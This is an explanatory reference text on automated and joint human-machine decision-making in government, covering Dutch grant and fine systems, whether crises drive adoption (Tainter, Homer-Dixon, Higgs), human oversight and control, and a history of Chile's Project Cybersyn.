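# Human and machine decision-making in government: whether societies will adopt it, and whether people keep control

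## Assistance, delegation, merger and control: the terms

Governments decide enormous numbers of individual cases, such as who gets a benefit, who pays a fine and whose tax return gets inspected. For most of the twentieth century, officials settled these cases by hand. From the 1960s, computers took over parts of the work, first storing records and printing letters, later proposing decisions and, in some agencies, issuing them. Some more recent systems and proposals would bring machines into decisions about laws, budgets and the use of force, and others would join many people and machines in a single procedure.

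Two questions recur in the debate about machine decision-making in government: will societies move their decisions to machines, or to joint human and machine procedures, and will people keep control if they do? Neither question has a clear answer while the word "automated" covers both a clerk who consults a spreadsheet and a system that fines motorists without anyone checking. This section therefore defines the terms first.

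### One claim, four arrangements

The Netherlands has handled students' applications for state grants in almost every possible way. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the changes.

At first, officials at the State Student Grants Department had great freedom to judge whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. Their decisions could also be unfair. They gave girls less than boys on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and ruled that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

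The first computers, introduced in the mid-1960s, did only clerical work, but automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. Formally, this is *machine assistance*, in which a machine informs or recommends and a person decides. The person is usually described as "in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026) give a usable test for this in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*: a person is in the loop if no decision can be made without that person's contribution.

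An office can formally have machine assistance while the machine in effect settles every claim. Officials in the Dutch grants office, Bovens and Zouridis write, "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decisions, and an official who does that for every file is still in the loop by the test. One reason this happens is volume. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and one that degrades into rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises. Another reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

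In *delegation*, a machine's output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. For example, a machine grants or refuses a claim and the letter goes out on Friday, unless a clerk spots a mistake on Thursday and stops it. The clerk is then "on the loop", which Baum and Laux compare to a switch. On an older engineering scale of automation that they discuss, moving from a required signature to a veto is a single step, from level five (the computer acts if the human approves) to level six (the human has a limited time to veto). But when the clerk is off sick, an office that requires a signature sends no letters, while one that only allows a veto sends all of them.

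The Dutch version of delegation gave the student less protection than that. From 1986, under a new Student Finance Act, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person assessed the case only if the student lodged a formal objection. The student therefore had to spot any error in a decision that no official had judged. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) classes appeals to a human reviewer as a remedy after the fact.

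In the last arrangement the machine decides alone and people are "out of the loop". The Dutch agency was moving that way around the turn of the century. Applicants increasingly entered their own data, the system could draw incomes from the tax authorities and personal details from the municipalities, and staff stopped handling individual cases. (A few legal staff still dealt with objections, so even here "alone" needs a qualification.)

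Designers and lawyers still make decisions, because they have to turn a statute into decision trees and choose how to define its vague terms. An administrative court rejected the way they had translated the Dutch rules on students' travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis see this work as a shift of discretion from the clerk to the designer. Eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) described large agencies in which systems had replaced human judgement on each case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes people as "over" the loop when they set a system's objectives and review its results in bulk.

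*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the loop terms to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Writers do not use them consistently. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher takes the three terms from the debate about military drones and applies them to tax enforcement. (Algocracy is his word for public decision-making that relies on algorithms in ways that limit human participation and understanding.) His on-the-loop system sifts data and issues arrest warrants or court summonses by itself, and officials then choose whether to act on them. Officials have no part in the decision to issue a warrant, but no arrest happens without them, so by Baum and Laux's test they are in the loop for the arrest. Baum and Laux accept that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the process.

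*Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the loop metaphor. In control engineering, a loop is a circuit in which a sensor reading leads to an action and the sensor then picks up the effect of that action. A student grant decision goes to the student but does not routinely go back to the tax office that supplied the income figure. The objection seems right, but the loop terms are probably too common to drop, and they do little harm if one keeps asking whether a decision takes effect when the person overseeing it does nothing.

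### Collective decisions and merged ones

*Collective decision-making* is a procedure that turns the views of many people into one decision, with or without machines. A village decides collectively when it votes by show of hands on whether to mend the bridge or the school roof. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces research on voting and public deliberation, including software that draws out voters' preferences, helps them delegate their votes and helps design the voting rules.

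Decisions that are automated but not collective are just as common. Bovens and Zouridis describe how Dutch speeding fines worked after a reform of 1990. A roadside camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data into a network, and the computers of a central collection agency issue the fine without anyone judging the case. Before the reform, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new law, a missing sign no longer lowers the fine. Nobody gathers people's views to decide on a fine, but a parliament voted for the law behind it, so one scheme can include collective and automated decisions at different levels.

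*Merged decision-making* is a procedure in which human and machine contributions are so interwoven that nobody can credit the result to either alone. Baum and Laux make a closely related distinction between "complementary" and "hybrid" intelligence. Their example of complementary intelligence is a judge who receives a computer's estimate of the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The judge weighs the estimate alongside the law and the facts of the case, and could have reached a view without it. Their example of hybrid intelligence is a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display, which overlays the patient's body with scans, live sensor data and the machine's classification of tissue. The surgeon sees boundaries that would otherwise be invisible, and could not have formed the same judgement unaided.

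Their test is that last point, whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. The answer is a matter of degree. An analyst whose intuitions have developed around a predictive model lies between the judge and the surgeon, and a benefits officer who has read a fraud score beside every file for ten years may well lie there too. Merger can also affect the person whose job is to check the machine. Baum and Laux imagine a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and has, over time, learned to see danger as the system's models represent it. The clinician can still overrule an alert, but the check is worth less because the machine has partly shaped the clinician's judgement, making it less independent.

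### Oversight and control

*Human oversight* is the task of monitoring a machine's decisions and correcting or stopping them when needed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that an organisation has to assign this task deliberately and that oversight often needs several layers. In a grants office, one person might check letters before they go out, another might study refusal rates over several months and order changes to the system, and a compliance officer might enforce the legal rules. For Baum and Laux, an overseer must also have the preparation and the position to step in, so a clerk who presses the button without looking does not count as an overseer, despite being in the loop.

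*Control* is the power to set an institution's aims, understand its decisions, overrule them in time and withdraw the machine. Oversight is one means to it. Scholars define control differently. Manheim and Homewood limit it to operational measures, taken before a system runs or while it is running, and count policy and later review as oversight. They take from management research a definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, in which being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The wider sense is more useful for governments because it covers losses of control that do not involve a machine acting against instructions. Chin and colleagues mention courts that face large amounts of AI-generated fake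 evidence. Such a court loses some control over its work even if humans make all its decisions.

Four questions make the wider sense usable on actual cases. They are this reference's own yardstick, assembled from the definitions above.

Control depends partly on who sets a system's goal. A clerk can supervise a grants system faultlessly even though it serves a goal that no minister or parliament chose. This can happen when a designer has to decide what "income" means and nobody reviews the decision. Chin and colleagues add that an institution must be able to reset its goals as well as set them, which matters for any scheme whose rules are now written into software.

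Danaher separates systems whose reasons people can put into ordinary language from systems that rely on factors too complex for anyone to follow. The Dutch decision trees belong, in principle, to the first kind. A model that has found its own patterns in millions of files may belong to the second, and then people in or on the loop have the authority to reject its decisions but are badly placed to judge when they should.

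Human control depends partly on who can overrule a decision in time. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a study of control over the most advanced AI systems, argues that information must arrive soon enough for intervention to change the outcome. For a student, an objection that succeeds in March is of limited use if the money ran out in November. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. No human can correct it in the moment, so people can influence it only by adjusting the settings beforehand. Gaube and colleagues warn of a worse arrangement, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to prevent it, even though the person appears from outside to be in control.

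People have very little control over a machine if they cannot get the work done without it. In both of the Dutch agencies that Bovens and Zouridis studied, the hundreds of case managers were gone, and the people who remained built systems, managed production or answered queries. A minister could still have ordered the computers off, but it is hard to see who would then have assessed the applications. Chin and colleagues list two ways this dependence can arise. People lose skills through long reliance on AI, and organisations cut staff on the assumption that AI can replace them.

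All four questions begin with "who", and the answers can come apart. "People keep control" may mean that officials do, or rulers, or voters, or everyone whom the decisions affect. Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to somebody and to some level, so that one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) takes up the political side. Workers who sit in cubicles clicking "approve" keep only formal control, it argues, and a state that has removed the human institutions in which people can resist an order becomes far more powerful while its power gathers in a few hands. (Whether such a state would have legitimacy, the moral right to make decisions that bind people, is a separate matter from whether someone controls it.)

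This can happen without malice, as the grants office example shows. A minister who once had to bring hundreds of wilful clerks into line can now change one decision tree, which gives the minister more control and the clerks less. Voters can dismiss the minister at the next election, though few of them could say what the software does. A student who is too young to vote can only submit the objection form.

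## The argument that crises push governments towards machines

A government is under *institutional strain* when there is a lasting gap between what it must decide or deliver and what its staff, money, knowledge and public trust allow. For example, a tax office is under strain if it permanently loses a tenth of its inspectors while tax returns keep getting more complicated. Losing the inspectors for one winter would not count, because the gap would be temporary.

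Some writers expect strain to push societies into governing with machines. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The problems that governments face grow faster than the capacity of their institutions.
2. In a crisis, governments adopt powers and tools that they keep afterwards.
3. Machines relieve whatever a government is short of: staff, speed, knowledge or trust.
4. People who distrust politicians will accept machines.

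The best-known work behind the first two premises comes from research on other subjects. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter studies why complex societies last or collapse, the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon wrote about scarcity in poor countries, and the economic historian Robert Higgs wrote about the growth of the American state. Even if they are right about everything, the argument still needs its last two premises to get from a struggling government to an automated one, and those premises have much less support.

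### Whether problems outgrow institutions

*Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) defines complexity as the number of different parts and roles in a society and the amount of organisation that holds them together. Societies add complexity because it usually solves problems. They set up an agency, hire specialists, write rules or collect more information. Each addition uses labour, money or energy, and people start with the solutions that need the least, so later additions tend to achieve less with the same resources. The damage comes from the total, even though each step looks reasonable and manageable to the people who take it.

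One of Tainter's examples is medicine. The basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000, while the diseases that remained were harder and more expensive to cure. He divides American life expectancy by the share of national product spent on health, and finds that the ratio fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. The ratio can fall that much even while people live longer. If life expectancy rises by a quarter and the share spent on health triples, for example, the ratio falls by 58%. The figure supports the claim that extra years of life have become more expensive, but it doesn't show that the institutions that provide them are failing.

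Tainter's example of failure is Rome. After the empire nearly broke up in the third century, Diocletian and Constantine doubled the army and enlarged the government just to keep what Rome already had. Taxes rose until peasants abandoned their land. In 476, unpaid Germanic troops overthrew the last emperor in Italy. In *Sustainability of Complex Societies* (1995), Tainter had already applied the same reasoning to the present, arguing that diminishing returns will limit how well contemporary societies can deal with global change. His account of collapse has rivals, however. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), which builds a physical model of his idea, says the origins of collapse are still debated.

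*The Ingenuity Gap* (Homer-Dixon, 1995) compares a society's requirement for ingenuity with the supply it actually delivers. Ingenuity here means ideas applied to practical problems, whether technical (a crop that survives drought) or social (a credit scheme for farmers whose crop has failed). The requirement is the least ingenuity a society needs to keep its people as satisfied as they are now despite some scarcity. Scarcity tends to raise the requirement because problems become more complex, less predictable and more urgent. It can also raise the supply, since higher prices reward people who find substitutes. But market failure, social friction, shortages of capital and the limits of science can all hold supply back, and if they hold it back enough, the society has a chronic gap between requirement and supply.

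Supplying ingenuity takes two stages. Someone has to think of a solution, and then someone has to deliver it. Software that drafts fifty drought plans helps with the first stage, but if landowners block all fifty, the supply of ingenuity has not risen, because Homer-Dixon counts only the ideas that a society applies. Drafting software helps least with social ingenuity, which he says technical ingenuity depends on. In his account, competent officials and politicians often provide social ingenuity by designing policies, bargaining and building coalitions.

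Homer-Dixon admits that he has no precise measure of ingenuity and calls his argument heuristic. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) summarises a later, more general version, in which the gap appears when the ingenuity needed to maintain a standard of living rises faster than the ingenuity supplied. Without units for measuring the ingenuity needed or supplied, nobody can say whether a particular ministry has such a gap, or how large it is.

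More recent writers describe a *polycrisis*, a set of crises in different systems that cause or worsen one another and so do more harm together than separately. A war might raise the price of grain in countries where a drought has already raised it and the government is still paying off pandemic debts. If three ministries each plan for one of these crises, they will underestimate the combined harm.

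Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025) reports an analysis of fifty years of data from 175 countries. Shocks coincided more often in some regions, such as Asia and Africa, and climatic, technological and conflict-related shocks often arrived together. Shocks coincided increasingly often between 1970 and 2000, but after that the trend varied by region. Coincidence alone can't show that one shock made another worse, which is the distinctive claim of the polycrisis concept. Drezner, in *So You're Worried About a Polycrisis*, objects that the warnings depend on powerful feedback effects that may not exist, and that much of the worry is really about climate change. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2026) reports a study whose researchers favour the concept but warn that casual use could turn it into a catch-all cliché.

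The complaint dates back to at least 1975, when political scientists were describing the governments of western Europe as overloaded with participants and demands that their bureaucracies could not handle. Those governments have lasted another half-century, though some, like the Dutch, automated a good deal in that time.

The argument can probably be made without a worldwide trend, which would be hard to establish. It is enough that particular offices are under strain, which can be measured by their vacancies, backlogs and waiting times.

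### What governments keep after a crisis

Higgs made the classic case in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows by a *ratchet*. He argued that it expands suddenly in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis.

That comparison is easy to get wrong, because an agency can end up bigger than it was before an emergency without there being a ratchet. An agency with 100 staff that grows by two people a year would have 110 after five years. If a five-year emergency takes it to 180 instead, and cuts then bring it down to 108, there is no ratchet. There is one if the cuts stop at 130 and the agency stays larger than it would have been without the emergency.

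Higgs cares less about staff numbers than about the range of decisions a government has authority to make, and his best evidence concerns these powers. In 1917, as a war measure, Congress let the president control dealings in gold and foreign exchange. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used the same law to close the banks, the first step in taking the United States off the gold standard. In 1918 a wartime labour board supported workers' right to organise. A recovery law of 1933 used almost identical language, as did the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, passed after the Supreme Court struck down the recovery law. Econlib's *Government Growth* adds the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, but notes that governments reversed much of their wartime expansion.

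His first explanation is that during an emergency the public wants the government to act at once and accepts less debate, and the government prefers measures whose costs are hard to see. Drafting soldiers at low pay, for instance, hides a cost that a tax to hire them would reveal. His second is that after the emergency, people who have lived with the new controls have learned to tolerate them, and some have jobs or privileges that depend on them.

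Software might follow the same path. For example, an agency buys an automated claims system during a pandemic. Two years later, the clerks who used to assess claims have left, a contractor depends on the income, and the system's mistakes fall on thousands of people who each lose a little.

The main objections are about how much of the growth in government can be explained by crises. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. He adds that many Western countries were well on the way to larger government before 1914. Sweden shows that a state can grow large without a great crisis, but Higgs never denied this, since his model also allows for steady growth between crises.

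In *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, Durevall and Henrekson (2010) statistically tested the spending version of the ratchet on Swedish and British data going back to the early nineteenth century. If the ratchet works through recessions, a slump should raise the share of national income that the government spends, and the next boom should lower it by less. They estimated the effects of slumps and booms separately, since equal effects would cancel out over time and leave no ratchet. They found some sign of a ratchet between the world wars, though it was apparently short-lived. In Britain after 1948 the difference between the two effects was clearer, but it arose because spending grew rapidly in good times, which is close to the reverse of the crisis argument. They conclude that the ratchet is not a general cause of growth in government spending.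 To explain the long rise from about 1860 to the mid-1970s, they point to the creation of modern public services such as education and health care.

These results weaken the claim about money more than the claim about powers, because a law like the one from 1917 costs nothing while it is unused. Staff numbers are also a poor measure of government power. According to the Independent Institute, an American think tank, federal employment rose from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024. The country's population more than doubled, so the federal workforce shrank relative to the population, but few people would say that federal authority shrank too.

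The second premise therefore seems sound if it means only that some emergency powers and tools outlast their emergencies. But that is no reason to expect the tools to be machines. In the period Higgs studied, governments responded to crises with boards, price controls and conscription, all of which needed large numbers of officials.

### How each shortage leads to a different machine

The choice of tool depends on what a government lacks, and a machine that makes up for one shortage can be useless against another.

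Staff shortages push an office from machine assistance towards delegation, at least where cases are numerous and alike. Suppose ten clerks each work seven hours a day and have 700 files to settle between them, which gives them six minutes per file. If the number of files doubles, they have three minutes. A machine that recommends an answer helps if a clerk can check the recommendation in that time. If a proper check still takes six minutes, the office has to hire people, let the queue grow, have clerks approve recommendations they haven't checked, or issue the machine's decisions without involving a clerk.

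A staff shortage can be an unintended result of reform. Social Europe's *Albania’s AI Minister Cannot Fix What Citizens No Longer Trust* describes how Albania vetted its judges and prosecutors to root out corruption and restore trust. About 47% of magistrates resigned, were dismissed or left because they failed to meet the criteria. Replacements arrived too slowly, and cases piled up. Governments can also create a shortage on purpose, as the United States did when it cut staff at federal agencies.

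When events move faster than people can respond, adding clerks doesn't help. A government then needs a machine that acts within limits people have set beforehand, like Baum and Laux's self-braking car. Many crises are slower, though. A drought, for example, leaves time for a cabinet meeting, and an official who says there is no time to consult may simply prefer not to. Higgs quotes the lawyer Felix Frankfurter, who complained in 1932 that people treated any plea for deliberation over emergency measures as obstruction.

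Governments that lack knowledge turn to machines that collect information, make predictions or run simulations. One example is Chile's Project Cybersyn (1971–1973), which aimed to bring up-to-date production figures from state-run factories to the government. Such a system need not decide anything, so a government can limit it to machine assistance. But officials turn to it because they don't understand the situation, which also makes it hard for them to notice when the system is wrong. Prediction may also work worst in crises. Pournaras and colleagues point out that machine learning often does poorly at modelling systems with delays, network effects and extreme events, and a polycrisis has all of these. They add that no established science determines what goal a government should optimise for. Officials with a forecast of next month's grain supply, for example, must still decide whether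 to feed cities or villages first.

Lack of trust is an unusual case because it leads to two opposite designs. One removes human discretion by taking a decision away from officials whom people suspect of taking bribes and giving it to a machine, which can't be bribed. The other spreads discretion more widely by involving the public through software that collects views or counts votes in a way that anyone can check.

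Albania appointed a virtual minister for public procurement in September 2025. Few European governments had more reason to worry about trust. Social Europe cites a 2024 survey, the Balkan Barometer, in which 11.6% of Albanians expressed trust in public institutions, against an average of 24.6% across the Western Balkans. But the article doubts that a machine can repair this without political will to tackle corruption. That is hard to dismiss, since the government that people distrust also chooses the machine, pays for it and decides what it may examine. A machine can make up for a shortage of clerks' hours, but it can't supply trust in the same way, because people can distrust the machine too.

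### Whether distrust of politicians becomes acceptance of machines

The available research suggests that people who distrust their government also tend to distrust its use of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a comparative review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 study in Thailand in which trust in AI in government depended largely on overall trust in government. Another study in the review found a "trust transfer" between administrative processes, local government, political leaders and government systems that use AI. These findings count against the idea that people who have given up on politicians will turn to machines instead, because trust in government AI would then be highest where trust in government is lowest.

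Information campaigns may not change this much. The review also covers a study in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust or support for a policy. Existing attitudes, such as worries about privacy and prior trust in government or in AI, predicted their answers better. A 2024 survey study in Portugal found that the most important elements in building trust in AI in public administration were transparency and strong regulation, which both depend on people and institutions outside the machine.

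The findings are still compatible with the fourth premise. For example, two residents might score their trust out of ten. Ana gives politicians 2 and a government AI system 4, while Ben gives politicians 7 and the system 6. Ben trusts both more than Ana does, as the idea of trust transfer predicts, but only Ana prefers the system to the politicians. To find people like Ana, researchers have to ask the same person to compare the two.

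Answers to survey questions that directly compare AI with politicians are hard to interpret. Someone asked "Would an AI system make better decisions than your elected representatives?" has to compare politicians they know, scandals included, with an imagined machine that has no supplier, no minister giving it instructions and no record of errors. The question also doesn't specify which decisions, and somebody who would let software time the traffic lights might be appalled to have it set the prison sentence for burglary. A "yes" may mean only that the respondent is angry with their representatives. If the survey offered "better representatives" as a third choice, some of those who favoured the machine would presumably choose that instead.

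Such a survey can show how many people prefer machines to human decision-makers and, if repeated with the same wording, whether that preference is growing. It cannot show that people would obey a machine's ruling against them, or that the machine would have legitimacy. Governments can also automate a great deal while the public is indifferent or unaware. Dutch students in 1986, for example, did not have to prefer a computer to a clerk before the computer began to decide their grants. The fourth premise therefore matters most for visible, political decisions and much less for routine ones.

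### What strained societies do instead

Tainter's own history contains three outcomes, of which Rome is only one. The Byzantine Empire, the eastern half that survived, faced a similar emergency in the seventh century and responded by simplifying. The emperor Heraclius halved military pay in 616. Around 659 the government halved it again but still could not pay, so it gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service. It merged provincial administration into the army and needed fewer tax officials. Much was lost, since cities shrank to fortified hilltops and there was little education beyond basic literacy. But the soldiers now fed themselves and fought for their own farms, and after 840 the empire nearly doubled in size.

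A modern state can simplify more gently. If a student grants office can't check everybody's income, parliament could give every student the same amount. The office would then need neither the clerks nor the software that replaced them, though rich students would get grants they don't need. Tainter calls deliberate simplification very rare in complex societies. He thinks institutions simplify only when they can no longer carry on as before.

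His third outcome is modern Europe, where centuries of war drove up complexity and cost, and new resources, first from colonies and later from fossil fuels, paid for it. The argument from crisis tends to leave out whether machines could play the same role. If software makes decisions much cheaper, it could work like a new fuel and let institutions keep growing. But software also brings contracts, security staff, auditors, appeals and rules of its own. A government that adds all this to the old procedures moves further along Tainter's curve and may gain little. The result probably varies from office to office, and a budget for the whole system, including checking and repairs, would show it better than the price of the software.

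Strain can also lead a society to pass decisions down. Homer-Dixon notes that communities and households produce many of the ideas that people need to cope with scarcity, and the handbook that Pournaras and colleagues introduce has chapters on how self-organisation can outperform crisis response from the top. Or it can lead to a strong leader. The public mood that Higgs describes, with its demand for action and impatience with debate, suits a president who rules by decree at least as well as it suits an algorithm. (The leader may like algorithms too, so these outcomes can overlap.)

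People may also reject the technology, as trust transfer would suggest where distrust is deepest. Some governments will want machines but be unable to use them. Homer-Dixon remarks that society needs ingenuity to get ingenuity. To automate, an office needs good records and people who can write a contract, test the product and notice when it fails. A badly strained office has lost many of those people. Adoption may therefore not rise steadily with strain. Moderately strained governments could adopt most, while the worst off could buy systems that never work or buy nothing.

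### What the cases would have to show

For the argument to hold in a given case, the strain has to come before the decision to adopt the machine. Ministers can call something a crisis after deciding how to respond, so vacancies, backlogs or budget figures from before the announcement are better evidence than the speech. The machine should also fit the shortage. A system for handling routine claims fits a lack of staff, but not a lack of trust. If the argument holds, the government should also keep the machine after the emergency has passed, and comparable governments under less strain should have adopted less, or later.

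The argument would be weaker if rich and well-staffed governments adopted machines first, if officials dropped their systems when the pressure eased, or if something other than crisis drove adoption. The push might come from sellers. Pournaras and colleagues report that large technology companies have often described democracies as "outdated technology" that innovation should replace, and a company could make that pitch to a government that isn't in crisis. Competition between states might also drive adoption.

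Any collection of well-known systems is also a biased sample. Governments that built a system leave contracts, scandals and court judgments behind. A strained ministry that instead raised a fee, closed a programme or let the queue grow leaves much less evidence, and few people write about it as a decision against machines. So even if every famous case began with a crisis, that would not show that crises usually lead governments to adopt machines.

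## Chile's Project Cybersyn, 1971–1973

In 1971 Chile's government owned far more factories than it knew how to run. Salvador Allende, a socialist, had won the presidency in 1970 with little more than a third of the vote, promising to nationalize the country's main industries by constitutional means. By the end of 1971, according to the historian Eden Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of Chile's most important industries. Most foreign managers left soon after a takeover, and many took the company's records with them, sometimes including the order book. Workers' committees ran the plants in their place, often with the help of an academic the government had sent.

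Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held a senior post at the State Development Corporation, the agency that carried out the nationalisations. In July 1971 he wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations) to managing companies. Flores wanted to increase the state's control over its new companies and raise production, according to KoozArch's *How to manage a national economy*. Beer arrived in November, and within eight days he and Flores's team had agreed on a plan for what became Project Cybersyn.

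The case partly fits the argument from crisis, because Chile did lack managers and up-to-date information, though the government had caused much of the shortage itself by nationalising so fast. Ambition also played a part. Beer recalls in *Brain of the Firm* that his Chilean colleagues liked the thought of leading the world in economic regulation. Chile planned to receive its economic figures daily, when by Beer's estimate even the most advanced countries received theirs about nine months late on average.

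### Why a ministry cannot answer every breakdown

Beer based his design on the *law of requisite variety*, formulated by the British cybernetician Ross Ashby. Ashby defined *variety* as the number of different states a system can be in. A regulator is anyone or anything that acts to keep a result steady despite disturbances. Under Ashby's law, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter.

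A bakery, for instance, might face four mishaps: the flour is late, the oven breaks, the baker falls ill or the power fails. Each needs a different remedy. A manager who has all four remedies can deliver bread every morning. If head office allows only two of them, the manager, however clever, can't deliver bread when either of the other two mishaps happens.

The law's more general form applies when no response gives the same result for two different disturbances. The number of possible outcomes is then at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With twelve disturbances and three responses, there are at least four possible outcomes, and a regulator who will accept only one outcome needs twelve responses.

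If ten measurements describe a factory and each can be either normal or abnormal, the factory has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Two such factories have more than a million combined states, and no ministry can prepare a response to each. It can reduce the variety that reaches it by filtering out normal readings, and it can leave most disturbances to people on the spot who already know how to fix them.

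Beer's *viable system model* is a scheme for doing both. It uses five functions to describe any organisation that can survive in a changing environment. Raúl Espejo, Cybersyn's senior project manager, labels them implementation, coordination, cohesion, intelligence and policy in *The Cybersystemic Praxis Demands Governance Innovations* (2015). In a textile company, implementation is the work of the mills. Coordination keeps two mills from claiming the same lorry. Cohesion is the daily running of the company as a whole, including how much money each mill gets. Intelligence means watching the outside world and the future, such as next year's cotton prices. Policy settles conflicts between present and future needs.

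Each mill is also a viable system with the same five functions. The company is itself one unit of the textile sector, which is part of national industry, which is part of the state. At every level, the people in charge are supposed to interfere with the units below only as much as needed to hold the whole together.

Beer sketched the model for Allende on a sheet of paper in the presidential palace. He had meant the president to fill the top box in the model of the whole state. But when he drew that box, Allende leaned back and said, "at last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

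### The four parts

The first part of Cybersyn was Cybernet, a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over a communications line. Telex was already old technology, but Chile had little foreign currency, and an undeclared American financial blockade made the shortage worse. The national computer centre could spare time on only one of its four mainframes, so the team needed a cheap way to connect factories throughout a very long country to a single computer in Santiago. The state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought and never installed.

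Each factory was to send in its figures every day. Teams of researchers visited the plants, charted how materials moved through them and chose ten or a dozen things to measure, such as stocks of raw material or the output of a machine that tended to hold up the rest. The figures also included absenteeism as a rough measure of morale.

Every measurement produced three ratios. If a mill weaves 60 rolls of cloth a day, could weave 80 with its existing equipment, and could weave 100 after investment, its productivity is 60/80, or 0.75. Its "latency" is 80/100, or 0.8, which shows how much investment might raise output. Multiplying the two gives overall performance, 0.6. The ratios let the same program monitor cloth, cement and fish without information about which product the figures described.

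That program, Cyberstride, was the second part of Cybersyn and was designed to discard ordinary fluctuations and flag unusual ones. The programmers used a new method of Bayesian forecasting, which updates the probability of several explanations as each figure arrives. If absenteeism jumps on a Tuesday, the jump could be a one-day blip, a permanent step to a higher level or the start of a rising trend. Wednesday's figure changes how likely each explanation is. Cyberstride was meant to warn managers early enough to prevent trouble, and Beer let them decide whether and how to act.

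The third part, CHECO, was a simulator of the Chilean economy that the government could use to try out a policy before adopting it. By September 1972 the team had an experimental model that covered national income, inflation and foreign exchange. Nobody wanted to rely on its results, mainly because it used out-of-date national statistics. Beer hoped to use daily figures from the factories instead, but this never happened.

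The fourth part, the operations room, is the best remembered. It was a hexagon ten metres across, in a building that had once housed *Reader's Digest*. People sat in chairs and pressed buttons in the arms to show any of 1,200 slides of charts on the screens. Beer insisted on large knobs that a person could thump, because he meant the room as a prototype for workers' committees, and many members of those committees did not type. People had to change the warning screens by hand because there was no money to connect them to the computer.

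### When a warning moved up

Cyberstride sent each warning first to the managers of the plant concerned, and nobody above them was to be told at that stage. The research team and the workers' committee were supposed to agree beforehand how much time the plant would get to fix each kind of problem. If the figure that triggered the warning had not recovered by then, a signal went automatically to the next level up.

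Suppose a mill's stock of yarn drops far below normal and the agreed recovery time is five days. If the mill hasn't found more yarn by then, the company learns of the problem on the sixth day and has its own deadline to fix it. If the company fails too, the signal goes to the sector, then to the branch of industry, and in principle to the minister. Beer thought it would be a disgrace if a signal ever reached the minister, because four levels of management would have failed.

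Beer called these upward signals *algedonic*, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. The rule for sending them applies Ashby's law quite directly, since a problem stays with the people who have the most specific remedies until there is evidence that those remedies are not enough. Beer made the signals automatic because managers might be too cocksure, too lazy or too corrupt to ask for help. In this report's terms, nearly all of Cybersyn was machine assistance. The upward signals were the exception because no person decided to send them, but they delegated only the reporting of a problem, and people still had to choose the remedy.

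### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners went on strike to halt the economy and create the conditions for a coup. The government had to keep food and fuel moving with the few vehicles it still had. It took over the telex network, extended it beyond industry and ran twenty telex machines in a command centre at the State Development Corporation. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used the messages to learn which roads were open, where their trucks were and who was about to run out of which supplies.

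Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. Beer reports a stronger claim by a senior minister, that the government would have collapsed on the night of 17 October without the cybernetic tools. Beer and the minister both had a stake in the project's success, and the claim cannot be tested. But even on the minister's account, the telexes helped by letting people exchange messages quickly. The forecasting software had little to do with it, and the operations room did not exist yet. A good telephone service with a well-organised switchboard might have worked about as well.

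The government kept the wider network after the strike, and ministries and the central bank joined it. Beer now wanted to apply cybernetics to far more of Chilean life. But Flores, who still thought Cybersyn useful, had seen that it could do nothing about runaway inflation, falling copper prices, hoarding or the threat of violence. A second truckers' strike in August 1973 proved him right. The government could again use the network to locate trucks and open roads, but it could not stop people attacking the trucks, and twenty people had died by the middle of the month.

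### How much of it worked

Beer writes that by about October 1972 some 70% of the nationalised industrial economy, around 400 enterprises, was "operating this system". His own figures suggest the project was less complete than this implies. At ten measurements per enterprise, 400 enterprises would supply 4,000 figures a day. In July 1972 the temporary version of Cyberstride was routinely processing thirty, and the permanent version did not produce its first printout until November. Most of the 400 enterprises were probably connected by telex, without software monitoring their production in any detail.

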